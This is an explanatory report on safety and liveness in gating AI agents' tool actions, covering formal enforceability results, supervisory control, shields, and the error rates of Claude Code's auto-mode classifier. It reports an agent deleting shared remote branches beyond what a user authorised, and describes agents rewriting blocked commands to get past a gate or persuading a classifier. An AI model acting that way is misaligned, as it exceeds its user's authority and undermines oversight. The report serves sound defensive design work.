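# Safety and liveness in gating the actions of AI agents

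## What a gate is, and how safety differs from liveness

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools: running commands, editing files, sending email, moving money. Some of these actions cause irreversible harm, so many agent products include a gate, which checks the model's proposed actions before they run. A gate that is too lax lets harmful actions through, and one that is too strict can block so much that the agent never finishes its task. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have used the terms safety and liveness for the two requirements involved. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. The distinction applies to agents almost unchanged, but a few of its consequences are counterintuitive and matter for measuring whether a gate works.

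### Agent, harness and gate

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents did more than their users wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from that log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". In git, the common version-control program, a branch is a separate line of work. Local branches are on one developer's machine, while remote branches are on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match them, and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones. The agent went past what the user had authorised while trying to help, not because it had been hijacked or had a hidden aim.

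The model in such a system only produces text. Other software has to turn the text into a command, run it and return the result to the model. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, call the software layer between the model and its environment the harness. It excludes both the model's weights and the target of the work, here the git repository. They divide it into eight components, including a permission model, which sorts actions into automatic, needing approval and prohibited, and a planning component, which governs when the agent stops. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) draws the boundary in much the same place. The harness has a large effect on results. In one comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, the same model scored 2% on 50 coding tasks in one harness and 12% in another.

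A gate is the part of the harness that allows, blocks, rewrites or defers a proposed action before it takes effect. Written instructions and sandboxes are not gates. The model may not follow an instruction such as "never delete remote branches"; as Gertler and colleagues point out, a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. A sandbox does enforce limits on access to files, processes and networks, but it cannot distinguish wanted from unwanted deletions within those limits. For example, Git deletes a remote branch with the same push command that publishes new work, so a sandbox that gives the agent unfiltered access to the server for publishing also lets it delete branches.

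Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has more than one kind of gate. Anthropic's hooks reference describes small programs that users attach to points in a run. A hook that fires before a tool call can allow the call, block it, pass it to the user or rewrite its input. In auto mode, the gate is a language model used as a classifier. File reads and edits inside the project go through without this check, but the classifier generally has to approve shell commands and web requests, based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It should block the deletion in the branch case, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and may try something else. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, terminal sessions start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283 onwards.

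### Safety and liveness in words

Safety and liveness properties both describe whole runs, so they apply to a trace, which is the ordered list of the actions and events of one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms and distinguishes them from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. An agent can write "I have cleaned up your branches" as the last line of its trace while every branch is still on the server. A requirement about deletions therefore has to refer to what the commands did rather than the agent's account of them.

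*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for programs in which several processes run at once and can interleave in too many ways to test. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In one of Lamport's examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never writes to a full buffer, and the liveness property is that messages keep flowing. If both processes did nothing, the program would satisfy the safety property but not the liveness property.

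Safety generalises partial correctness, which means that a sequential program never stops with a wrong answer, and liveness generalises termination, which means that it does stop. Robert Floyd had already shown how to prove both of these older properties. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. In a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, he says he took the two terms from Petri nets, a formalism for concurrent systems in which they have formally quite different meanings.

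### The formal definitions

"Bad thing" and "good thing" are loose terms, and they did not both have exact definitions until the 1980s. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the run stops. A property P is the set of sequences that count as acceptable.

P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning, its first i states, such that any continuation β of those states also gives a run outside P. Later authors call that beginning a bad prefix. In the branch example, the requirement that the agent delete no remote branch without authorisation is a safety property. A trace that violates it fails at an identifiable step, when the server carries out the deletion. Even if a colleague restores the branch from a backup ten minutes later, the trace still contains the unauthorised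 deletion.

P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some continuation β such that α followed by β lies in P, which means no finite beginning can violate it. For example, a requirement might be that the old local branches are eventually gone. An agent that has spent nine hours reading the commit history has not violated this, since it could delete them all in the next minute. The definition requires only that some sequence of states would complete the trace acceptably, even if this agent, behind this gate, could never produce that sequence.

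Alpern and Schneider note that safety and liveness properties also need different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. This suits a gate well, because a gate checks one step at a time and can test whether each step would preserve the condition. A liveness proof uses a well-foundedness argument, which in the simplest case shows that some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall forever. For the branch task, that quantity could be the number of old branches left, which a blocked command does not reduce.

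Safety has so far proved easier than liveness in work on agents. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) presents an architecture that enforces global invariants on every state change, but the paper leaves liveness to a follow-up. Some work does address liveness. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines 30 properties for agents and their tasks, including liveness and fairness.

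### Splitting a requirement in two

A user usually wants the branch agent to finish the task, which is a liveness property, and to delete nothing unauthorised, which is a safety property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

Their proof is topological (safety properties are the closed sets of a certain space, liveness properties the dense ones), but the construction behind it needs no topology. Given any requirement P, a run passes a point of no return when one of its finite beginnings can no longer be continued into a run in P. The safety half contains every run that never passes such a point. The liveness half contains every run in P, plus every run that does pass such a point. The runs in both halves are exactly those in P. The second half is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation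 in it. Either some continuation is in P, or none is, in which case the run is already past the point of no return and every continuation belongs to the half by definition.

For the branches, the safety half is "nothing unauthorised is ever deleted", and the liveness half is "the task is eventually finished, or something unauthorised has been deleted". The liveness half can be simplified to "the task is eventually finished", because combining either version with the safety half gives the same property. Total correctness, the classic goal for sequential programs, splits the same way into partial correctness and termination.

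The requirement that a run eventually finish is purely about liveness only if the run can still reach a finished state from any point. Suppose "finished" includes the condition that nobody's unmerged work has been lost. An agent that destroys the only copy of a colleague's branch then makes finishing impossible at a definite step, so the requirement is partly about safety.

Approval rules also combine safety and liveness. "The agent only reads until the user confirms, and the user does confirm" has the form that Alpern and Schneider call "until". Its safety half forbids the agent from doing anything but reading before the user confirms, and its liveness half requires that the user eventually confirms. A gate that defers a deletion to a person can guarantee the safety half by itself, but it depends on the person for the liveness half.

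### The gate that blocks everything

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies these definitions to agents that call tools and models a block as an action with no external effect. A run is judged by the effects that remain once all blocks are removed, so adding a block cannot create a bad prefix. If a gate blocks every action from the first step, the list of effects stays empty. Every run begins with an empty list, so the empty list cannot be a bad prefix unless the requirement rules out every run.

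A gate that blocks everything therefore satisfies every satisfiable safety requirement on the agent's actions, even those nobody has written down. On the branch task, it would allow no violations, but it would also leave every old branch in place. A count of violations cannot distinguish this gate from an excellent one, so a gate's safety figure means little unless it is reported with a figure for completed work.

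The result is limited because Ray's model leaves out the time a block takes, the retries it provokes and its effect on the agent's memory, any of which can change what the agent proposes next. The result also applies only to rules "on the agent's actions". If an agent has opened a firewall port for maintenance and the rule is that the port never stays open longer than an hour, blocking the command that closes it causes a violation. Blocking alone also cannot enforce rules that require an action, such as a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation.

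### Deadlock, livelock and fairness

A run has stalled when it has stopped advancing. One cause is deadlock, in which each party waits for another and no permitted step can break the wait. For example, a gate might hold a deletion until the branch's owner confirms it, while the owner's dashboard lists only requests from runs that have ended. The run cannot end until the deletion goes through, so the owner never sees the request, even though every component is working as designed.

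In a livelock, the agent keeps acting but makes no progress. The agent proposes the deletion, the gate blocks it, the agent rewrites the command as a script, the gate blocks the script, and so on. Each step is permissible and the trace grows, but the agent deletes none of the old branches. Livelock violates what Alpern and Schneider call starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often. It is the harder of the two to recognise from outside, because any finite stretch of it looks like the early part of a run that is about to succeed.

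An agent can also stall without waiting or looping, by reaching a dead end (a state from which no permitted action leads to completion) and giving up. The run then terminates. Termination was the standard example of liveness for a sequential program, but it is not enough for an agent, which can terminate with its task unfinished. Claude Code's auto mode stops the model after 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total and hands the session to a person, or ends the process if there is no interface for a person. This rule turns a potential livelock into a halt, which saves time and money, but the old branches are still there. In Alpern and Schneider's model, a halted run repeats its final state forever, so "the branches are eventually gone" is false once the run halts, though it was not false at any earlier moment.

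Deadlock involves both safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider list deadlock freedom as a safety property, because entering a deadlock is a discrete event that irreversibly violates it. Designers can therefore check for deadlock as they would for any forbidden state. But deadlock is bad because it is one way a task can fail to complete, and "the task completes" is a liveness property.

Whether a system is live also depends on assumptions about its parts. If an adversary may freeze any component indefinitely, nothing is guaranteed to happen. Lamport therefore limited liveness proofs to what he called "legitimate" executions, in which every process that has not halted gets to move infinitely often. This is a fairness assumption. Under the usual weak form, anything that stays continuously ready from some point on eventually gets a turn. Under the strong form, anything that is ready infinitely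 often gets a turn, even if it is sometimes not ready in between.

The difference between weak and strong fairness matters for approval requests. Suppose a reviewer eventually answers every request that stays open, but the harness withdraws each request after ten minutes and files it again. No request stays open, so weak fairness doesn't guarantee an answer and the agent may wait forever. An answer is guaranteed only if the reviewer is strongly fair.

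We also have to make assumptions about the language model, whose behaviour is random. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and enforcement methods, safety for such agents becomes probabilistic, so some logics state that a property holds with at least a given probability. Liveness also becomes probabilistic. If the model has at least a 5% chance of finding a permitted way forward after every block, regardless of what happened before, it eventually finds one with probability 1. This guarantee may not hold if each failure makes the next success less likely. For example, if the chances are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the probability of ever succeeding is below one half, even though success always remains possible.

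This last case resembles a disagreement in Lamport's paper. Keller had earlier counted a system as live as long as the desired event never became impossible. Lamport agreed that this is often adequate in practice, but objected that a process could still wait forever, or that an unforeseen "resonance" in the implementation could make it wait far longer than seemed likely. An agent that always has a permitted route but never takes it would count as live under Keller's definition, even though it is useless to its user.

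### Which error breaks which property

A gate makes two kinds of error. Under-blocking means letting through an action it should have stopped, and over-blocking means stopping one that was authorised and harmless. Under-blocking corresponds to a safety failure more closely than over-blocking corresponds to a liveness failure. If the gate lets one unauthorised deletion through, the trace has a bad prefix and the safety property is violated, however well the gate does for the rest of the run.

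A false block does not by itself violate liveness. Suppose the user wants a local branch deleted, its work is already merged, and the gate refuses when the agent proposes to delete it. This false block takes up time and some computing, and may interrupt the user, but the trace can still continue to a finished task. The agent may delete the branch another way or ask the user. Anthropic reports that a false block in auto mode leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds an alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the same pattern, with the agent either finding a safer way or asking. These are the developer's own accounts, and how agents respond to refusals is an empirical question, but the logical point does not depend on the answer. No finite number of false blocks violates a liveness property. Liveness fails when the blocks add up to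 a stall, either because they close every route to completion or because the agent never finds the route that is open.

A single miss therefore breaks a safety property, whereas the harm from a false block depends on what happens next. The same rate of false blocks can be a nuisance in one harness and stop the task from finishing in another. A user may reasonably require that the gate never block a legitimate action, but that is a further safety property, with the first false block as its bad prefix, and it doesn't guarantee that the work gets done.

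### Deadlines

In practice, a requirement that an agent finish a task usually has a deadline, such as "the branches are cleaned up within 30 minutes". "The task finishes eventually" is a liveness property, but adding any specific deadline makes it a safety property. If the state includes the clock, a trace that reaches minute 30 with the task undone is a bad prefix, because no continuation can meet the deadline.

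A gate that blocks everything will miss the deadline. This does not contradict the earlier result, because meeting a deadline depends on time as well as on the agent's actions. Time passes whether or not the gate blocks, so a block can help cause the violation, as with the open firewall port.

Lamport recognized from the start that, for real programs, it is not enough to prove that something must eventually happen, because one wants it to happen within a reasonable time. He gave the example of a small program that counts down from a number n and then halts. No single time limit covers every n, because n can be arbitrarily large. Agent tasks also vary in size, so a task involving three thousand stale branches needs a longer limit than one involving three.

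Every practical test of liveness therefore measures a bounded substitute, usually completion within a limit on minutes, steps, tokens or money. A finite test can refute this substitute but not liveness itself. However, someone has to choose the limit. A run cut off at minute 30 might have finished at minute 31 or been in a livelock since minute 2, and the test records both as the same failure. A tight limit can make a slow gate look deadlocked, while a loose one lets a run pass even if it made hundreds of pointless retries before succeeding.

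## Which rules a gate can enforce by blocking

Firewalls, operating-system kernels and agent gates all watch a program's steps and intervene when the next step would break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied the simplest version, a monitor that can only stop the program, and proved that it can enforce only safety properties. Later researchers gave monitors more powers, which let them enforce more rules. Most of those powers depend on delaying or undoing actions, so monitors lose them when an agent's actions are irreversible.

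### Monitors that can only stop a program

In Schneider's proof, such a monitor observes only a single run, so whether a run is allowed must depend on that run alone. This excludes restrictions on information flow, because whether a run leaks a secret depends on what the program would have done had the secret been different. The monitor also cannot see future steps, so it has to reject a run that would be unacceptable if the program stopped now, even if the next step would have made it acceptable. Any rejection must also come after a finite number of steps. Under these constraints, every violating run has a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property.

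To enforce such a rule, the monitor tracks a state. Schneider's automaton for the rule "send no message after reading a file" has two states. In the initial state, the monitor allows every step. Reading a file moves the automaton to the second state, which has no transition for sending, so if the program tries to send, the monitor stops it. The automaton captures the intended rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending. An agent with a shell can email a file, upload it, push it to a git server or hide its contents in a web address.

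A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original rule, but it may stop runs that the original rule allows, as a gate that blocks everything does.

### Holding actions back and releasing them later

To rule out excessive blocking, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) set two requirements in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through satisfies the rule. It is transparent if it preserves every run that already complies. A gate that blocks everything can be sound, but it is not transparent unless the rule forbids all activity.

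A stop-only monitor can meet both requirements for any safety property if doing nothing is acceptable and the monitor can compute whether a finite run complies. But transparency covers only runs that comply throughout, so a stop-only monitor may end a long and useful run at the first attempted violation and still count as transparent.

*Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) defines edit automata, more powerful monitors that can suppress individual actions and insert others, as well as stop the program. An edit automaton can hold an action back while the program carries on as if the action had happened. Once the held sequence satisfies the rule, the monitor releases all of it. Databases handle transactions in a similar way, recording a group of changes privately and publishing them together.

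This technique enforces some liveness properties. Suppose a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record. The monitor holds every action until the program tries to write the record, then releases the whole sequence. If the program never tries, no action takes effect, which also satisfies the rule. Ligatti and colleagues show that the technique works for what they call renewal properties, in which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are.

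Even a monitor that holds actions until it can safely release them cannot enforce some liveness properties. Suppose a program must eventually close every resource it opens. With two resources, it can open A, open B, close A, reopen A, close B, reopen B and so on forever. The program follows the rule, but at least one resource is always open after the first step, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release the held actions.

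Holding an action back works only if the program can continue without the action's real effect. Ligatti and colleagues give the counterexample of email, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide that the message should not have been sent. Many agent actions are like this because the agent needs the real result to choose its next step. The technique still works when a private copy can supply realistic results. For example, a coding agent can edit and test a copy of a repository, and the harness can wait to publish the changes until the tests pass.

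### What a sound and transparent gate can enforce

Ray asks the same question for gates that must decide on each action before it takes effect. The gate bases each decision on the actions that have already taken effect and the new proposal, and it may allow, block or replace the proposal. It cannot hold an action, such as a payment, for later, so Ray uses a stricter form of transparency, which requires that if the proposed run complies, the gate must pass every action unchanged as soon as the agent proposes it.

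Ray's Theorem 1 states that a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property that at least one run satisfies and the gate has enough memory to recognise good prefixes. These are the finite beginnings of runs that are not yet bad. To enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, for example, the gate must keep a running total for each recipient and day. The theorem also assumes correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data, but in practice these answers often come from classifiers that can make mistakes.

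One direction of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the run with an automaton that recognises good prefixes. The gate blocks an action exactly when it would make the prefix bad, so the run it permits never contains a bad prefix, and a compliant run is never blocked.

For the other direction, suppose that a rule is not a safety property. Then some infinite run x violates the rule but has no bad prefix, so every finite prefix of x also begins some compliant run. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of x in order. At each step, the same history and proposal also occur in a compliant run, where transparency requires the gate to allow the action. Since the gate's decision depends only on the history and the proposal, it must also allow the action in x. The gate therefore allows every action in x, and the run violates the rule.

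The theorem holds if soundness means that an infinite run satisfies the rule, as this argument requires. Ray's formal definition is weaker and requires only that the run contain no bad prefix. A pure liveness property has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allows everything would enforce it under that definition.

### A payment that must be confirmed

Ray's counterexample is the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm", applied to an agent whose payments are irreversible. Suppose the agent first proposes to pay.

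When an agent proposes a payment, the gate cannot determine whether the agent will later confirm it. Suppose the gate blocks the payment. If the agent would have paid and then confirmed, its run would have complied with the rule and the gate changed it, so the gate is not transparent. Suppose instead that the gate allows the payment and the agent then only reads account balances forever. None of these later actions is the one that breaks the rule, and blocking them all would not produce a confirmation, so the gate is not sound.

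Replacing the action does not help, because a materially different action would break transparency and an equivalent payment raises the same problem. Random decisions don't help either if the gate must be sound and transparent with probability 1. An edit automaton could enforce the rule by holding the payment until the agent confirms it, but only if the payment can wait and the agent can confirm it without the bank's response.

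Designers can change the rule or the tool instead. "No payment without a prior confirmation" is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it by blocking. This rule also forbids the harmless sequence of paying and then confirming, so the agent has to confirm first. Or the harness can offer a single tool that pays and then issues the confirmation itself. The guarantee then comes from software performing an action rather than blocking one, and it holds only if that software keeps running and the confirmation service responds.

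### Why blocking cannot enforce a deadline

A deadline is a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing and the limit expires anyway. If the limit is set in program steps instead, stopping the program stops the count, so the monitor can enforce it. This works only if the monitor ends the run, because the count would keep rising if a gate returned an error and let the agent continue.

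Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, make the distinction precise by dividing actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and ones that it can only observe. A clock tick is only observable. Their paper compares two rules that both involve time:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. A monitor can enforce this by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed.
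- After a request, delivery must follow within three time units. Suppose a request and three ticks have occurred. The run still complies, because delivery could come before the next tick. If the fourth tick comes first, it breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot refuse it.

A rule is therefore enforceable only if every violation can be traced to a controllable action. This also explains the case of the firewall port that may stay open for at most an hour. A gate could block every request to open the port, which would be sound but would prevent legitimate maintenance. It would be better for the harness to set a timer when the port opens and close the port after an hour.

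### Supervisors that keep completion possible

Even a gate that is sound and transparent for its rule can leave an agent unable to finish its task, because a safety rule does not require the agent to finish. Supervisory control, a branch of control theory that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s, adds the requirement that the agent always be able to finish.

In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham (1989) model a system as states linked by events, with some states marked to show that a task is complete. In their example, a machine moves from idle, the marked state, to working, and then either back to idle or to a broken-down state, from which a repair returns it to idle. The system is nonblocking because every possible sequence of events can continue to a marked state. Without the repair event, it would not be, because a machine that broke down could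 never return to idle.

A supervisor restricts such a system by disabling controllable events. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) apply this idea to agents, treating tool calls as controllable and tool results and human decisions as uncontrollable. Their supervisor is safe if the system can never reach a forbidden state, and nonblocking if there is always a permitted route to a finished state. It is also maximally permissive, meaning it refuses an action only when necessary to keep the system safe or able to finish.

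In one of their examples, an agent deploys software releases, and no release may go live after an incident has frozen them. A simplified version shows how to compute the supervisor. An asterisk marks events that the gate cannot refuse.

```
ready --start rollout--> rolling out --rollout ends*--> live (finished)
                              |
                          incident*
                              v
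                     rolling out, frozen
                              |
                        rollout ends*
                              v
                  live during a freeze (forbidden)
```

The computation works backwards from the forbidden state. An event that the gate cannot refuse leads there from "rolling out, frozen", so the gate must keep the system out of "rolling out, frozen" too. An incident, which the gate also cannot refuse, can move the system into that state from "rolling out", so the gate must refuse "start rollout". This is safe, but the release can never go live, so no supervisor for this system is both safe and nonblocking.

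Gu and Zhu conclude that safe deployment needs a step that the supervisor can refuse after the rollout has started. In a two-phase rollout, the agent first stages the release where users cannot reach it, then switches it on with a separate command, which the supervisor can refuse. In this simplified version, the command takes effect at once.

```
ready --start rollout--> staged --switch on--> live (finished)
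                         |    ^
                 incident*    freeze lifted*
                         v    |
                     staged, frozen
                              |
                          switch on
                              v
                  live during a freeze (forbidden)
```

The gate now has to block only one event, "switch on" during a freeze. It can allow the rollout to start because, with the extra step in the workflow, an incident no longer leads unavoidably to the forbidden state. Without that step, even a more accurate gate would have had to block every rollout.

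"Nonblocking" is weaker than liveness. It guarantees that the run can still finish, which resembles Keller's notion of a live system, but not that it will. The freeze may never be lifted, or the agent may never issue the final command. Gu and Zhu show that the maximally permissive supervisor is not always the least disruptive one for an agent that retries after refusals.

The supervisor's safety guarantee depends on the model matching the real system and on every action passing through the gate. The supervisor checks the order and number of actions rather than their full content, so it would miss a secret hidden in the arguments of a permitted call. Computing the supervisor requires listing the reachable states, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the workflow description. This is feasible for a release process with a few dozen conditions, but much harder for an agent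 with an unrestricted shell.

### Shields for learned policies

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a policy for choosing actions by trial and reward, developed a similar device called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two positions for it. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. In this report's terms, a post-posed shield is a gate that rewrites actions.

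The designers compute the shield in advance by treating the problem as a game against the environment. The shield must avoid every state from which the environment could force a violation. In the paper's example, a car is heading for a cliff. The shield has to slow the car down well before the step that would take it over the edge, because by then the car may be unable to stop. This requires a model of how the car moves, which can be coarse but must include every dangerous behaviour.

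Most shields enforce only safety. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that also enforces liveness, by changing the probabilities with which a policy chooses its actions. The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. It also identifies groups of actions that the policy must keep taking to make progress, and counts how often the policy could take one but doesn't. Each missed chance adds a fixed amount, γ, to the weight of the progress actions, and the count resets when the policy takes one.

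Suppose a robot chooses "keep working" with probability 0.9 and "go to the charger" with probability 0.1, and γ is 0.1. After nine missed chances, the weights are 0.9 for working and 1.0 for charging, so the robot goes to the charger with a probability of about 53%. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, it removes "keep working" after 170 missed chances, and the robot has to charge. If γ is 0.5, this takes 34 missed chances.

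Anand and colleagues prove that a policy under this shield satisfies the specification from any state in which the specification is still achievable. If γ and the threshold are low enough, the shield also barely changes the policy's behaviour over any fixed number of steps. The limit in Ray's theorem does not apply to this shield because it pushes the policy towards useful actions instead of waiting for the policy to propose them.

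The method requires a known map of states and actions, and access to the policy's probabilities. A gate on a language-model agent usually has neither, because it receives only one proposed command and nobody has a complete map of what a shell can do. MPI-SWS's *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems* describes an extension of the work to tool-using language models. So far, the extension translates written procedures into formal compliance checks and symbolic models, which could eventually supply part of the missing map.

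### Repairing a system that is already in violation

All these designs assume the run starts in an acceptable state. If a power line is already overloaded when the agent takes over, no run can satisfy "no line is ever overloaded". Ligatti and colleagues found that an unsatisfiable rule is the one computable safety property that no monitor can soundly enforce. The designer has to choose another rule for repairing the overload.

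In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared such rules on a simulated power grid. A language model proposed control actions, and the gate tried each one on a copy of the simulator before admitting or rejecting it. After a rejection, the model could propose another action from the same state. The simplest rule admitted an action only if the next state had no violations. If no single action can fix every violation, this rule blocks even the first step of a multi-step repair, and the system stays in its original, unsafe state.

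One alternative measured progress by the total severity of all overloads and admitted an action if that total did not rise by more than a small margin. Another allowed any change in severity as long as no new line became overloaded. The rule that Zhou and colleagues propose also checks each overloaded line separately, forbidding new overloads and allowing almost no worsening of existing ones.

| Rule for admitting an action | Repairs in three selected scenarios | Repairs in all 24 scenarios | Unsafe actions admitted, of 42,410 |
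|---|---|---|---|
| Next state has no violations | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 | 0 (follows from the last row) |
| Total severity does not rise beyond a margin | 9 of 21 (best margin) | 96 of 120 | 17,200 |
| No new violations | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 | 26,817 |
| No new violations, and almost no worsening of any existing one | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 | 0 |

Without any gate, the model repaired only 1 of the 21 cases. For the repair figures, the researchers chose scenarios that needed several actions and were known to be repairable. The last column comes from a separate test with no language model, in which the researchers listed physically unsafe actions on grids with both voltage and line-loading violations and checked which ones each rule would admit. These counts compare the rules on that list and do not estimate how often an agent would propose such actions.

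Both looser rules can admit an action that nearly doubles the severity of one line's overload. If two lines have overload severities of 10 and 10, an action that changes them to 19 and 0.1 lowers the total from 20 to 19.1 and overloads no new line. The total can also fall while a new line becomes overloaded, for example when a single overload of 2 becomes two of 0.9. Zhou and colleagues prove that no single score avoids this problem, because any score ranks some pairs of states in which one state is better in one respect and worse in another.

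The line-by-line rule's count of zero unsafe actions admitted is less surprising than the other counts, because the rule directly forbids new and worsening violations. The strictest rule also admits none, because any state without violations passes the line-by-line test. This count therefore doesn't distinguish the rule that repaired every case from the rule that repaired none.

The line-by-line rule lets a severity rise by 5% per step, which could compound to about 48% over an eight-step episode. It also blocks any repair that has to make something worse first. Zhou and colleagues found an acceptable order of actions in all 689 of the repairable two-violation cases they checked, but such an order may not exist in other domains. For example, a coding agent that replaces an old interface may have to break passing tests before it can fix them. The gate also needs an accurate simulator, which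 exists for power grids but not for how people respond to an email.

Even under a suitable rule, the agent still has to make the repair itself. In a second set of tests, on battery storage in buildings, Google's Gemma-3-12B model completed 10 of 15 repairs under the line-by-line rule, while two of the other three models completed all 15. In the scenario where Gemma failed, the gate admitted every action Gemma proposed, but Gemma never took the last step that the other models found.

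## The trade between false blocks and missed violations

Most of the results so far assume that a gate can tell whether an action breaks the rule. But no program can compute with certainty whether "clean up old branches" covers branches on the shared server. A gate that enforces rules about what the user authorised has to judge what the user meant, usually with a language model, and it sometimes blocks authorised actions and allows unauthorised ones.

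### Error rates, thresholds and operating points

The false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions that a gate blocks, and the miss rate is the share of violating actions that it allows. Many papers call these the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Overall accuracy can be high even when one of these rates is also high. If one action in a thousand is a violation, a gate that allows everything is right 99.9% of the time but misses every violation.

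Ray describes a fallible gate as a judge plus a threshold. The judge gives each proposed action a risk score, for example from 0 to 100, and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but blocks more legitimate work. Each threshold gives a false-block rate and a miss rate, and this pair is the gate's operating point. A gate that blocked 30% of proposals at random would have a false-block rate of 30% and a miss rate of 70%. Random blocking always gives rates that add up to 100%, so a useful gate needs a total well below that.

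The best operating point depends on how common violations are and how much harm each type of error does. When people cannot agree on the harms, they can cap the rate of the worse error and minimise the rate of the other, an approach named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of cancer diagnosis, where telling a sick patient that they are healthy is the worse error. For a gate on irreversible actions, the natural choice is to cap the miss rate.

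### The frontier

Suppose a gate must allow or block each branch deletion based only on how the deletion relates to the user's request. The figures in this example are invented.

| What the user said | Share of legitimate deletions | Share of violating deletions | Ratio of violating to legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the branch | 80% | 5% | 0.06 |
| Named a related goal | 18% | 45% | 2.5 |
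| Nothing relevant | 2% | 50% | 25 |

The gate should start blocking where the ratio is highest, because blocking there catches the most violations per false block. Blocking only the bottom row gives a false-block rate of 2% and a miss rate of 50%. Blocking the middle row as well raises the false-block rate to 20% and lowers the miss rate to 5%. To reach a miss rate of exactly 10%, the gate has to block everything in the bottom row and block each action in the middle row with probability 8/9, which gives a false-block rate of 18%.

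Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 that no other rule based on the same evidence does better. Ray's Theorem 2 applies their result to gates. For any fixed body of information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, and these points form a curve called the frontier. A stronger model or a combination of several models can bring a gate closer to the frontier, but not past it. The theorem covers a single decision and assumes that the gate does not influence what the agent proposes.

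Only more information can lower the frontier. Suppose the gate also has a record of who created each branch. In the middle row, deletions of the user's own branches account for 17 of the 18 percentage points of legitimate deletions, but only 5 of the 45 points of violating ones. The gate can allow these deletions and block the rest of the row. At the same 10% miss rate, the false-block rate falls from 18% to 3%. A fact that is equally common among legitimate and violating deletions in each row would not help. Ray points out that the theorem concerns the best possible use of the information, and that extra context can make a particular prompt perform worse.

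Beno (2026) found such a limit in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, which tested models that score tool calls against a list of rules. Ten models caught all the hazards in 20 very long actions, but each caught only 65.2% of them when Beno cut the actions to their first 16 kilobytes. Switching among these models would not have recovered the missing text.

### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

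In March 2026, Anthropic published the design and error rates of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness hides the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something, and it hides tool outputs because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

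Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs made it perform worse on a test set of overeager actions, where the agent had exceeded what the user authorised. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, answers with a single token, block or allow. If it flags an action, a reasoning stage reads the same input and writes out its reasoning before deciding. The gate blocks the action only if both stages return block. Because the reasoning stage can only release actions that the filter has flagged, adding it can lower the false-block rate and raise the miss rate, but it can't raise the false-block rate or lower the miss rate.

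| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

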